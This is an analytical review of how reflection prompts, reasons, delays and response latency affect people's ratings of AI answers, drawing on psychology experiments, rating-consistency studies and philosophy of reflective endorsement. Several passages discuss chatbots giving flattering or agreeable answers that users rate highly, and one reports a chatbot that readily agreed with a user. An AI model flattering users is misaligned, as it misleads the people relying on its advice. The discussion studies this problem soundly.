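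Most real answers mix these kinds. The warning about ibuprofen is correct but rather blunt, and a beautifully written condolence note might get the dead man's name wrong. The table therefore applies better to parts of an answer than to whole answers. A form could ask the rater for evidence about the facts but let them judge the tone without explaining why.

### What the rater already knows

Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989), in *The disruptive effects of explaining attitudes*, had people analyse the reasons for their political attitudes. According to Wilson and colleagues' summary in the poster paper, only participants who knew little about politics changed their attitudes afterwards. These participants were more likely than knowledgeable ones to think of reasons that conflicted with one another and with what they had thought before.

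When a rater's thoughts about an answer are mixed, the few she writes down can easily misrepresent the whole, even if she has no tendency to pick the ones that are easiest to describe. Suppose she has ten thoughts about a condolence note, six favourable and four unfavourable, and writes down three at random. The chance that most of those three are unfavourable is one in three. If eight of her ten thoughts are favourable, the chance falls to one in 15, and if nine are, it is zero.

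The poster study provided a second test. The researchers asked participants how many art courses they had taken at school and university, and split them at the median. The first eight participants were not asked this question, which left 35 people in four groups, or about nine in each. The table gives their average ratings on the nine-point scale.

| Art courses and condition | Art posters | Humorous posters | Difference |
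|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer courses, control | 7.39 | 3.63 | 3.76 |
| Fewer courses, listed reasons | 5.56 | 6.08 | −0.52 |
| More courses, control | 6.25 | 4.17 | 2.08 |
| More courses, listed reasons | 6.50 | 4.97 | 1.53 |

Among women with less training, listing reasons turned a large preference for the art posters into a slight preference against them. Among those with more training, the preference shrank by only about half a point. This pattern fits the theory's prediction, but the statistical evidence is weak. The effect of listing reasons was statistically significant only in the first group, which does not establish that the effects in the two groups differ. A direct test of that difference gave a p-value of 0.10, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about one time in ten if training made no difference to the effect.

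The later telephone survey showed a similar pattern. Among women with less training, satisfaction averaged 0.21 in the control group and −0.54 in the group that listed reasons. Among women with more training, the averages were 0.14 and −0.02. The direct comparison was again not significant (p = 0.14). A different test was significant, but it compared the women with less training who listed reasons with the other three groups combined. They could be the least satisfied group partly because listing reasons lowers everyone's satisfaction. Training also made no detectable difference to which poster people took home.

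Wilson and colleagues also measured how consistent each woman's reasons were:

consistency = larger of (reasons for liking, reasons for disliking) / total number of reasons

Someone who gave four reasons for liking a poster and one for disliking it would score 0.8. For the art posters, people who listed reasons averaged 0.80 if they had more training in art and 0.65 if they had less. For the humorous posters, where art training presumably helps little, the averages were 0.71 and 0.73. This fits the explanation, but the result comes from only 18 people, and the difference between the two kinds of poster was not quite significant (p = 0.08).

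Studies of basketball predictions seem to suggest the opposite. Halberstadt and Levine's participants considered themselves experts and still did worse when they gave reasons. In another study, described in *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, Tina Kiesler and her colleagues (2001) gave people a 25-question basketball test and had them predict tournament games. Accuracy rose with knowledge up to a point and then fell, and the most knowledgeable people made the worst predictions. Their reasons showed that they relied too much on specific facts and too little on base rates. Kiesler's team had everyone give reasons, so the study doesn't show whether the most knowledgeable people would have done better without giving them.

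These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. The studies of politics and posters measured whether people changed their minds, which knowledge seemed to make less likely, while the basketball studies measured whether people were right. A person with consistent beliefs will give consistent reasons and keep her opinion, whether or not it is correct. A rater who firmly believes that any medicine sold without a prescription is safe can give three consistent reasons for choosing the reassuring answer, and reflection will not change her rating. A pharmacist will be just as consistent but will choose the answer that gives a warning.

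The effect on ratings of AI answers probably depends on whether the rater knows what makes one answer better than another. An experienced programmer may know this for a sorting function but be no better than anyone else at judging which of two tutorials a beginner would find clearer. For condolence notes, the closest thing to such knowledge may be having written or received many of them. A developer who wants written reasons would do better to ask people with relevant experience than to ask all users, though the evidence from posters is too limited to show how much better.

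### Explaining an answer, or just trying harder

An instruction to reflect before rating can take many forms, and the wording appears to make a large difference. Isler and Yilmaz (2022) made the broadest comparison in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*. They randomly assigned 3,667 people online to one of 18 conditions and gave everyone the same five questions. One was the well-known problem that asks for the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 pence, though the answer that comes to mind is 10.

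The next table shows some of the results. The effect size, d, is the difference from the control groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The last column shows how each technique changed how much people said they had relied on reason.

| What participants did | Average score out of 5 | Effect on score (d) | Effect on self-reported reflection (d) |
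|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant (two control groups) | 2.24 | | |
| Explained each answer in at least a sentence | 2.55 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Earned 20p for each correct answer | 2.53 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Practised on three trick questions and saw the right answers | 2.75 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Practised, read explanations and wrote a summary | 3.17 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Followed an instruction to rely on reason | 2.26 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
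| Followed an instruction to rely on emotion | 1.44 | −0.53 | −1.65 |

An instruction to rely on reason did not improve people's scores, but it had a very large effect on how reflective they said they had been. Some may have believed they had been more reflective, and others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A developer who added "please think carefully" to a rating form could therefore find that raters readily say they did, even though their ratings are no better.

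Explaining each answer helped a little, but the result was only just significant in a study with many comparisons. Explaining also did not clearly beat both control groups when Isler and Yilmaz compared it with each separately. *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020) had earlier found a larger benefit in an experiment with 1,748 people. Those who justified their answers outscored a control group that did a neutral writing task, with an effect size of 0.40.

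The questions may explain part of the gap between the two studies. The 2020 test used riddles, one of which asked what position a runner is in after overtaking whoever was second. Many people say first, but the answer is second. These riddles depend more on careful reading and less on arithmetic than the bat-and-ball problem does. Writing a sentence of explanation may make people reread the question, which is often enough to solve the riddles but not the bat-and-ball problem. If so, writing explanations should help raters notice when an AI answer ignored part of the user's request, but help less with errors they can't find by rereading.

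Participants who wrote the explanations also took longer, averaging 250 seconds on the four riddles compared with 77 seconds for the writing-task control group. Kutlu's experienced workers needed only a couple of extra seconds to copy out a passage, so the extra time depends heavily on what people have to write.

Training had the largest effect, and a developer could do something similar by having raters judge a few fluent but wrong answers before they start, then showing them the errors. However, participants in these experiments practised on trick questions and were then tested on more of them. Isler and Yilmaz acknowledge that this similarity could explain the benefit and that it's unclear whether their results extend to other tasks. Such training would make little sense for condolence notes, where there is no error to reveal.

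Isler and colleagues also warn that asking people to justify their answers can encourage socially desirable ones when a task concerns willingness to help others. Ratings of personal advice may have the same problem. A rater who liked an answer because it took the user's side might find that hard to write down, and instead choose the answer they could give a more respectable reason for. That could reduce sycophancy in the ratings, but the developer would be learning which answers raters are willing to defend, and those may differ from the answers they want for themselves.

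### Attending to feelings

Another kind of prompt asks people to notice how they feel about something without explaining why. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments by Millar and Tesser (1986) and by Wilson and Dunn (1986) in which this did not disrupt attitudes the way listing reasons did. They suggest that focusing on a feeling can strengthen it, whereas looking for reasons may bring up thoughts that conflict with it.

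Millar and Tesser argued that whether it is better to focus on feelings or reasons depends on the behaviour. Attitudes people report after attending to their feelings should predict what they do for enjoyment, and attitudes they report after thinking about reasons should predict what they do as a means to an end. A rater judging a condolence note could imagine opening it the day after a funeral and notice her reaction, which might keep her attention on the tone she would otherwise struggle to describe.

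Asking people to attend to their feelings would be a bad idea with the medicines, because the reassuring answer feels better. In Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, telling people to rely on emotion did more damage than putting them under time pressure. Someone who attends to her feelings about a flattering chatbot will probably notice that she likes it. A feelings prompt preserves people's spontaneous reactions, so it is useful only when those reactions are worth preserving.

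### Arguing against one's own choice

People who have chosen an answer tend to look for evidence that supports it and disregard evidence against it. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) investigated whether this explains why people are often too sure of what they know. In their first experiment, participants listed reasons for and against each of two possible answers to a question before choosing one. Their confidence then matched their accuracy more closely. In a second experiment, participants chose first and wrote reasons afterwards. The match improved when they wrote a reason against their chosen answer, but not when they wrote only a reason for it.

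Their procedure is close to a pairwise comparison, since people had two options and had to consider both sides of each. But the improvement was in how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Someone who was 95% sure of a wrong answer and is now 65% sure is better calibrated but still chooses wrongly. For AI ratings, this would help if raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer and the developer uses that information. If the developer keeps only the choice, most of the benefit is lost.

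In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a related prompt on a matter of opinion, the death penalty. Supporters and opponents judged research about it more evenly when asked to consider how they would have judged the same study if its results had gone the other way. Asking them to be fair and unbiased was much less effective, which resembles the later finding that telling people to rely on reason did not improve their scores.

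Arguing against oneself does not always work either. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers predicted whether they would achieve their goals in their cases. To reduce overconfidence, the researchers asked some of them to think of reasons they might fail, but this did not improve their calibration. Lawyers may already know the weaknesses of a case and discount them, or the outcome may depend on things they can't foresee.

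A rater who prefers the reassuring answer about ibuprofen would have to write a reason against it. If she vaguely remembers that warfarin interacts with many drugs, the prompt could remind her of this and lead her to check a reference. If she has never heard of these interactions, she may write only a minor objection, such as that the answer was a bit long. With the condolence notes, having to criticise the one she likes could make her think of an objection she had not felt before, and Wilson's results give some reason to worry that she would act on it.

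### Explaining how something works

In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) distinguished listing reasons for supporting a policy from explaining how the policy would produce its effects, because a reason may simply appeal to a rule, a value or a feeling. They predicted that people who tried to explain a mechanism would discover how little they understood, and that this would moderate their opinions.

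In the first experiment, 198 people rated how well they understood six policies, such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, then explained in detail how two of them worked. Their ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured how extreme each opinion was by its distance from the middle of another seven-point scale:

extremity = |position − 4|

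Among people who gave their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. In a second experiment, explaining mechanisms again made opinions more moderate, but listing reasons did not.

Later attempts to repeat this mostly failed. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three preregistered replications, two of them close replications of the second experiment (306 and 405 people) and one of a third experiment (343 people). Participants reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but none of the key effects on their opinions was significant. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one other attempt, from 2023, which also failed.

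The part that replicated could still be useful. A rater who has to explain how ibuprofen affects someone on warfarin may realise that she doesn't know. The replications suggest that this often won't change her rating. It would help if the form let her look up the drugs or leave the pair unrated. If she can only pick A or B, she may make the same choice with less confidence.

Fernbach and colleagues cite research in which people became more extreme after thinking about why they held a position, whereas Wilson's participants changed their preferences after giving reasons. The results may differ because of how consistent people's thoughts were. Going over the reasons for a settled political view should make someone more committed to it, since most of those reasons favor one side, while a person with mixed thoughts about a poster may change her opinion as she explains it. None of these experiments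 tested this explanation by using the same prompt with both kinds of material.

Breaking a judgment into parts may also make it less extreme. Fernbach and colleagues describe an experiment by Linville (1982) in which people evaluated a chocolate-chip cookie. Those who first rated six qualities, such as chewiness and butteriness, gave less extreme evaluations than those who rated only two. This fits the result of Wilson and Schooler's course study and is another reason to be wary of long checklists.

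### Rating before or after giving reasons

A rationale can influence a rating only if the rater starts thinking about it before the rating is final. Asking for the rating first should therefore limit any effect of listing reasons, including any benefit. Some evidence suggests that the benefit disappears for puzzles. In one of Isler and Yilmaz's conditions, people had five seconds to answer each question, then saw their answer again and had at least ten seconds to confirm or revise it while explaining their reasoning. They averaged 1.69 correct answers at first and 2.22 after revising, compared with 2.24 in the control group and 2.55 among people who explained their answers from the start.

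This result is hard to interpret because the first answer was hurried. People who revised were recovering from the time limit, which few had kept to, and another group recovered about as well without writing explanations. A fairer test would let people answer at their own pace before explaining. Still, the result fits the concern that people stick to an answer once they have given it, as some of Ghosh's participants may have done.

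In the first policy experiment, people who gave a position only after explaining had an average extremity of 1.19, compared with 1.28 for those who had also given one before. The earlier rating may have made people slightly less willing to moderate their positions, but the difference is small, and the failed replications give little reason to rely on it. Koriat and colleagues' second experiment shows that reasons can also help after a choice, as long as they are reasons against it. Those reasons made people's confidence more accurate, and a person can lower her confidence without admitting that she chose wrongly.

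The best order therefore depends on the kind of answer. For the condolence notes, a rater who scores first and explains later gives the developer her spontaneous judgment, even if her explanation is unreliable. For the medicines, she should look up the drugs before she scores. The procedure for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, in which raters may look up facts but score before they explain, could protect judgments of taste while still letting raters check facts.

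## Whether waiting before rating helps

Someone who rates an AI answer a day after reading it may feel less strongly about it, remember less of it, have thought about it more, or have learned something new. Suppose a user reads the reassuring answer about warfarin and ibuprofen in the evening. By morning, its friendly tone may affect him less, and he may remember only its claim that ibuprofen is fine with food. He may wonder why the answer never mentioned side effects. Or his sister, a nurse, may have told him about the bleeding risk.

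His feelings, memory and thoughts can change during any wait, but his sister could have warned him about the risk a minute after he read the answer. Without her, he could have waited a month and still not known about it. A developer who wants raters to be better informed can give them the information immediately. To test whether waiting itself helps, researchers would have to keep raters from getting new information during the wait, and most studies of long delays haven't done this.

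A delayed rating form must also either show the answers again or rely on raters' memory. Raters who see the answers again are partly giving a second immediate rating, while those working from memory may judge whatever they remember best, which could be the closing line of verse in the fuller condolence note.

### Thinking about the choice or about something else

The boldest claim about waiting is that people make better complicated decisions if they stop thinking about them for a while. In *On Making the Right Choice*, Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006) argued that conscious thought is precise but can handle only a few facts at once, while unconscious thought, which happens when a person's attention is elsewhere, can weigh many more. They therefore expected conscious thought to work better for simple choices, such as oven mitts, and unconscious thought for complex ones, such as cars.

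In the main experiment on complex choices, participants read about four imaginary cars, each with 12 good or bad features. The best car had nine good features, the worst had three and the other two had six each. For the next four minutes, some participants thought about the cars while others solved anagrams. According to the MIT Press Reader excerpt by Newell and Shanks, 60% of the distracted participants chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who deliberated, the same rate as random guessing. But each group had only about 20 people, so the difference is about seven participants.

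The researchers also interviewed 54 shoppers leaving two stores and phoned them a few weeks later. At the furniture store IKEA, customers who had thought less about their purchase were more satisfied with it. At a department store selling simpler goods, customers who had thought more were more satisfied. However, the researchers did not assign shoppers to think more or less, and someone may think longer about a sofa because they have doubts about it.

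Both groups in the car experiment waited four minutes, so it cannot show whether either way of spending the wait is better than choosing at once. Dijksterhuis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with apartments in which some participants chose immediately, and the distracted participants did best.

Newell and Shanks object that the experimenters decided which car was best by fixing how much each feature counted, so that cupholders could matter as much as fuel economy. Suppose car A has nine good features but poor fuel economy, while car B has six good features, including its fuel economy. A driver gives fuel economy a weight of x and every other feature a weight of 1:

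A = 9

B = 5 + x

The experimenters weighted all features equally (x = 1), so A wins by 9 to 6. But B is the better car for anyone who gives fuel economy more than four times the weight of any other feature. In later studies, including one by Newell and Shanks's group, researchers asked participants how important each feature was to them. Most participants chose the option that their own weights favoured, whether they had deliberated, done something else first or chosen at once.

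In a paper also called *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) reported a much larger test, using the conditions under which supporters of the theory had found the strongest effects. Each of 399 students in Amsterdam made two choices, one between four cars and one between four apartments. They thought about the options before one choice and spent three minutes on a word-search puzzle before the other. The students picked the best option 61.9% of the time after the puzzle and 58.2% of the time after deliberating, a difference that was not statistically significant.

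The team also combined 61 results from experiments of this kind. On average, these slightly favoured distraction, with an effect size of 0.15. But the significant results favouring distraction came from small studies, and suspiciously few small studies found equally large effects in the other direction, probably because researchers had not published them. Correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.018, which is practically zero. *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* (Acker, 2008) had already found little evidence for the theory across 17 experiments.

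Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that participants had already made up their minds while reading, so what they did next didn't matter. Half of the students could deliberate for as long as they liked. They took only 23 seconds on average and chose the best option about as often as those who had to deliberate for three minutes. If raters also decide while they read, a compulsory pause before rating will mostly delay the same rating.

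One weakness of that inference is that the students saw 48 facts for two and a half seconds each and could not look at them again, whereas a rater can usually reread both answers. She might use a pause to notice that the warning mentions bleeding and the reassuring answer doesn't. Even so, the best reason to expect little from a short pause is Ambady's study of teachers, in which waiting a minute made ratings no more accurate.

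### A night to think

Economists have tested longer waits. They estimate the value of something people can't yet buy by describing it and asking people whether they would pay a certain price for it. Respondents usually answer in the same interview, but in some experiments they have a night to think first. Cook, Jeuland and colleagues (2011) review this work in *Giving stated preference respondents "time to think"*.

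In a 1992 study in Nigeria, Dale Whittington and his colleagues asked people what they would pay for public water taps or a private connection. Those who had a night to think said they would pay about 37% less for the taps and 32% less for the connection than those who answered at once. A 1993 study of sanitation in Ghana did not find a consistent effect, as extra time lowered only what households with a water connection said they would pay for a sewer.

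Cook and colleagues then combined their own surveys about cholera and typhoid vaccines in India, Mozambique, Vietnam and Bangladesh. Giving people a night to think reduced the average amount they said they would pay by about 40%. It also made them more certain of their answers, and the amount still fell when the researchers left out people who were unsure.

The survey in Hue, Vietnam, also tested whether people's choices were consistent. In *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines* (2007), Cook, Whittington and colleagues asked 400 people to make six choices each between a cholera vaccine, a typhoid vaccine and neither. The researchers designed the choices to reveal contradictions, such as preferring vaccine X to Y and Y to Z, but Z to X. People who had a night to think contradicted themselves less often than those who did not, though contradictions were rare in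 both groups.

However, the people with extra time had taken the choice cards home, where they could work at their own pace and compare one answer with another, which a rater waiting for a form to reappear could not do. The interviewers also finished with the group that answered at once before starting on the other, so the groups took part at different times. *Mimicking Real-Life Decision Making in Health* avoided that problem by randomly assigning 613 people in Sweden to groups. They chose which unexpected findings from a genetic test they would want to hear about, and those with time to think chose more consistently. Most of those with extra time had used it to reread the information, and about a quarter had talked to their families.

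Most respondents with extra time in the vaccine surveys also consulted their spouse or other relatives, so the fall in what people would pay may be due as much to conversation as to time. Cook and colleagues suggest several other explanations. People may agree to a price to please the interviewer, then reconsider after she leaves. A long talk about cholera may also make a vaccine seem very important until they remember their other expenses. This last explanation is the closest to a feeling that fades, but we can't tell from the surveys how much it contributed.

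It is also hard to tell whether the lower amounts were more accurate. People often say they would pay more for something than they actually do, so a lower figure may well be a better prediction. But the new vaccines were not on sale, so the researchers could not compare the answers with what people bought.

If these findings carry over to AI answers, they apply more directly to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings than to pairwise comparisons. A user who is less enthusiastic about everything the next day will give fewer thumbs up, but may still prefer the same answer. If waiting a night lowers the scores of both condolence notes by one point, the gap between them stays the same, and the usual reward-model formula uses only that gap. Waiting would change what a model learns from comparisons only if it affected one answer more than the other. This could happen if the pleasure of a flattering answer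 fades faster than the value of a blunt but correct one.

### How much ratings change anyway

Raters also contradict themselves without being asked to reflect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study from October 2026, had participants compare pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. The chatbot had used personal information about the participant for only one answer in each pair. Three days later, ten participants compared some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

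| Original preference | Same answer preferred three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Some of the other 24 pairs may have been ties the second time, since participants could rate two answers as about the same. The sample is also small, so the true overall figure could easily be below 60% or close to 80%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Still, because of the inconsistency, the researchers used only strong preferences to train and test their reward model.

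In a study of delay, a researcher who sees a third of raters change their minds may wrongly conclude that waiting made them reconsider. Suppose 100 raters compare the two condolence notes, and 60 choose the fuller one. After three days, 16 of them switch to the plain note, but 16 of the other 40 switch to the fuller one. Although 32 people have changed their minds, the fuller note still has 60 supporters. If 24 had switched to the plain note and only eight the other way, 32 people would still have changed their minds, but support for the fuller note would have fallen to 44, which would suggest that something had turned people against it.

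The mistake is even easier to make if the researcher contacts only people who chose the fuller note. In the first case, 16 of those 60 now prefer the plain one, which looks like regret, but the researcher would miss the equal number who switched the other way.

A better experiment would randomly assign raters to choose either at once or after three days. Each rater would choose only once, so nobody could stick to an earlier rating, and comparing the two groups' choices would show the effect of the delay. The researcher would also have to keep raters from looking anything up, or give both groups the same information. The experiment would need nearly 400 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in support for the fuller note.

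In a larger study of repeated choices, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), people chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they might gain and whether they had committed violent crimes. The researchers analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled so that people would not recognise the pairs.

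On average, 6% to 20% of a participant's answers to a repeated pair differed from the answer that participant gave most often. The figure was higher for pairs that involved more trade-offs. It isn't directly comparable with the chatbot figure, because it measures departures from a usual answer rather than agreement between two occasions. If someone gives her usual answer 80% of the time, the chance that she gives the same answer on two occasions is

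0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

By this rough calculation, the most unstable kidney choices were about as unstable as the chatbot comparisons, although the kidney study involved decisions about life and death rather than AI answers.

Participants who took longer over their choices were slightly less consistent, even after the researchers adjusted for how difficult each choice was. Thinking longer may not have caused the inconsistency, since people who are torn may both take longer and change their minds more often. Still, taking a long time over a choice is not good evidence that the person has settled on it.

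Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to the patients' features in each session. Over time, some people relied on fewer features. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should probably prefer their earlier choices. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later choices better. The researchers conclude that they can't tell which explanation is right from the choices alone and would need to know people's reasons. But the reasons people state can be unreliable, so asking for them may not be enough.

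Because the same pairs appeared twice within a session, a researcher can measure the effect of time by comparing how often people changed their answers in one sitting with how often they changed them days apart. Only the difference between those two rates could be due to the delay.

### After people have used the answer

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested BITE, a browser extension that asks users to rate their own chatbot conversations and sometimes asks again after something related has happened. Eight people used it for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which had both an initial and a follow-up rating, on average 44 hours apart. Most of the conversations were about homework.

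| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

For each of the five qualities, users' opinions of the answer worsened more often than they improved. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and with five qualities tested, a result so close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 is weak evidence. The 71 pairs of ratings also came from only eight people, so one or two disappointed users could account for much of the pattern.

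The bigger problem for measuring the effect of waiting is that BITE asked again when it found an email on the same topic as an earlier conversation, with enough words in common. A user who had asked for help planning a trip, for example, might see the second form when a hotel booking arrived. By then, she would often have compared prices, read reviews or found out that the chatbot was wrong. The form also showed her the original answer and a summary of what she had done since. If her trust fell, the cause could be time, the reminder or anything she had learned in between.

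The participants mostly mentioned things they had learned. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, and a colleague then pointed out that it was no longer in force. Another read several research papers after discussing a school project with a chatbot, then raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy. A third said answering the surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her, so taking part in the study may itself have affected the ratings.

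The 111 conversations without a second rating may also have differed from the rest. Advice that a user ignored, or followed without sending or receiving an email, was less likely to prompt a follow-up. To isolate the effect of time, the researchers would need to ask about some conversations at random moments, with the same reminder, and find out whether the user had learned anything relevant. Gebreegziabher and colleagues designed BITE to capture what people think after using an answer. Its triggers suit that purpose but make it a poor test of whether waiting helps.

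Ratings given after use can be more accurate, as they were for the person who learned that the policy had changed, but they can also be worse. A user who takes ibuprofen with warfarin and feels fine the next day may trust the reassuring answer more than before, even though he was only lucky. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish better judgment from hindsight bias because they did not measure whether the advice had objectively worked.

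### When the chatbot is slow

A slow chatbot also makes users wait, but the wait comes before they have an answer to judge. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for three writing or advice tasks. Each reply began to appear after two, nine or 20 seconds, depending on the group. Once a reply started, its text appeared at the same speed for everyone.

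Participants who waited two seconds for an answer rated its thoughtfulness 5.76 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.09 for those who waited nine seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. They also rated the answers slightly less useful than people who waited nine seconds (6.19 against 6.44). The delay made no significant difference to trust. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 thought the AI was thinking or processing their request, although the software was only holding the reply back.

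The higher ratings are therefore not evidence that waiting improves judgment. Only five people said they used the time productively, for example to plan their next question or reread the instructions. The others may have judged the answers as quickly as they would have without a delay, but with a better impression of the chatbot.

This could distort comparisons between a fast model and a slow one, since raters may score the slow model higher because of the delay itself. Developers can avoid the problem by giving both models the same delay or by hiding both answers until they are complete. Raters could use a pause after the answers appear to think about them, although the experiments with cars and apartments suggest that many would already have decided.

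## What this means for measures of endorsement on reflection

Some researchers and companies want AI judged by what people endorse on reflection, because people's immediate ratings favor flattery and experts can settle only some questions. An expert can't tell a user how much his sister's friendship is worth to him, for example. Under this approach, AI is still judged by the user's own standards, but his first reaction isn't assumed to reflect them. But if asking people to reflect can change their preferences, the approval measured in a survey may be a result of asking them to reflect.

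### Three things endorsement could mean

Suppose a user complains to a chatbot that his sister has not repaid a loan. The flattering answer says that he has been generous and she has been selfish. The candid answer points out that he never told her when he needed the money back. He prefers the flattering answer when he first reads them. What he would endorse on reflection depends on what the phrase means:

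- Approval after a prompt is what he says when a form has just asked him to reflect. He lists his reasons, notices that the candid answer gives him something to do, and picks it.
- Lasting approval is what he still says later, when nobody is asking him to reflect. Two weeks on, he may be back to preferring the flattering answer.
- Idealised approval is what he would say if he knew the relevant facts and could think about them calmly. He doesn't know that his sister has lost her job. If he did, he might reject both answers and ask for help writing to her kindly.

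Researchers can measure approval after a prompt to reflect in a few minutes and lasting approval in a few weeks. Nobody can measure idealised approval directly, because no real rater has all the facts and a perfectly clear head, so a developer has to estimate it. People may measure one of these and claim to have measured another. For example, a company might announce that 70% of users endorsed its chatbot's advice on reflection when it only has the ratings they gave right after listing reasons.

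### Why reflection might carry authority

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. He called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. One of his examples is an addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. When the addict gives in, he acts on his strongest desire, but it is one he would rather not have. Frankfurt thinks this addict identifies with his desire to abstain and not with his craving.

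A user could choose a flattering chatbot every evening while wishing he didn't enjoy the flattery so much. A thumbs-up would record only the enjoyment. Frankfurt calls a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire, and he accepts that people can form these thoughtlessly. His theory therefore gives more support to asking users which of their reactions they want to act on than to asking them to think for longer.

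In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed testing moral principles against considered judgments, which are the ones people make when their moral sense is least likely to be distorted. He excluded judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. People would then adjust their principles and judgments to each other until the two fitted, a state he called reflective equilibrium. He also described a person's good in terms of the plan of life they would choose with full knowledge of the relevant facts, which is close to idealised approval.

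Rawls was writing about justice and whole lives, so his tests may not apply well to chatbot ratings. But his list of bad conditions for judgment suggests that a developer could inexpensively improve ratings by discarding or repeating those made in such conditions, without asking anyone to write down reasons. For example, a user who is furious with his sister is in a poor state to judge advice about her, and so is an annotator who will earn more by finishing quickly.

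Valerie Tiberius, in *The Reflective Life* (2008), is more cautious about how much reflection people need. She argues that people live well, from their own point of view, when they can approve of how their lives are going in light of their values, but that a wise person also knows when to stop reflecting and become absorbed in a friendship or a piece of work, because stepping back at the wrong moment can spoil either. Someone could therefore decide, on reflection, to choose among a chatbot's condolence notes by feel. A survey that made her justify each choice would then override a way of choosing that she endorses. It would be better to ask her occasionally whether she is happy with how she uses the chatbot.

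### Two sceptics

Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers expect too much of reflection. One of his arguments is that requiring reflection leads to a regress. Suppose a person should not trust a desire until she has reflected on it. Her verdict is another mental state, which presumably needs checking too, and so does the verdict on that. If she may stop after one round, it is unclear why she could not have trusted the original desire.

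His other argument is empirical. Given findings such as Nisbett and Wilson's that people give plausible but mistaken reasons for their behavior, he thinks looking inward can make people more confident without making them more accurate. He accepts that reflection sometimes helps, but he sees it as one psychological process among others, to be trusted only as far as it is reliable. It may well be reliable enough when a prompt sends a rater to a drug reference, but it may not be when the prompt asks her why she likes a poster.

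In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), John Doris argues that people's choices often have causes they would not accept as reasons if they knew about them. A rater might choose an answer because it appeared on the right of the screen, for example. Doris argues that people usually can't rule out such influences by introspection, so whether a choice counts as someone's own shouldn't depend on whether they know accurately why they made it.

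He still thinks people can act on their values, and that they do so largely by explaining themselves to one another. He thinks even an inaccurate explanation can help, because other people will then expect the speaker to live up to it. If he is right, the brother may learn more about what he values by talking to his sister than by filling in a form. But the argument is weaker if the brother talks to a chatbot that agrees with whatever he says.

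### The companies' own documents

Anthropic includes the idea of endorsement on reflection in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have and which it uses in training. Under the January 2026 text, the model should not be sycophantic or encourage people to rely on it too much when this isn't in their genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills.

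The word "would" makes this idealised approval, so Claude is supposed to work out what the person would endorse, without necessarily asking. It has some evidence, such as the user's stated goals. Askell and colleagues also point to accumulated human wisdom, which treats flattery and manipulation as corrosive and moralising as disrespectful, but they warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. They want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to. This is roughly the difference between Frankfurt's addict and someone who is glad to have the desires he has.

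This passage sets a standard for reliance but gives no way to measure it. Checking whether Claude meets the standard would require asking users or guessing what they would say. Anyone who asked would also need to know whether the question had changed users' answers.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company wants its models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is organised around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

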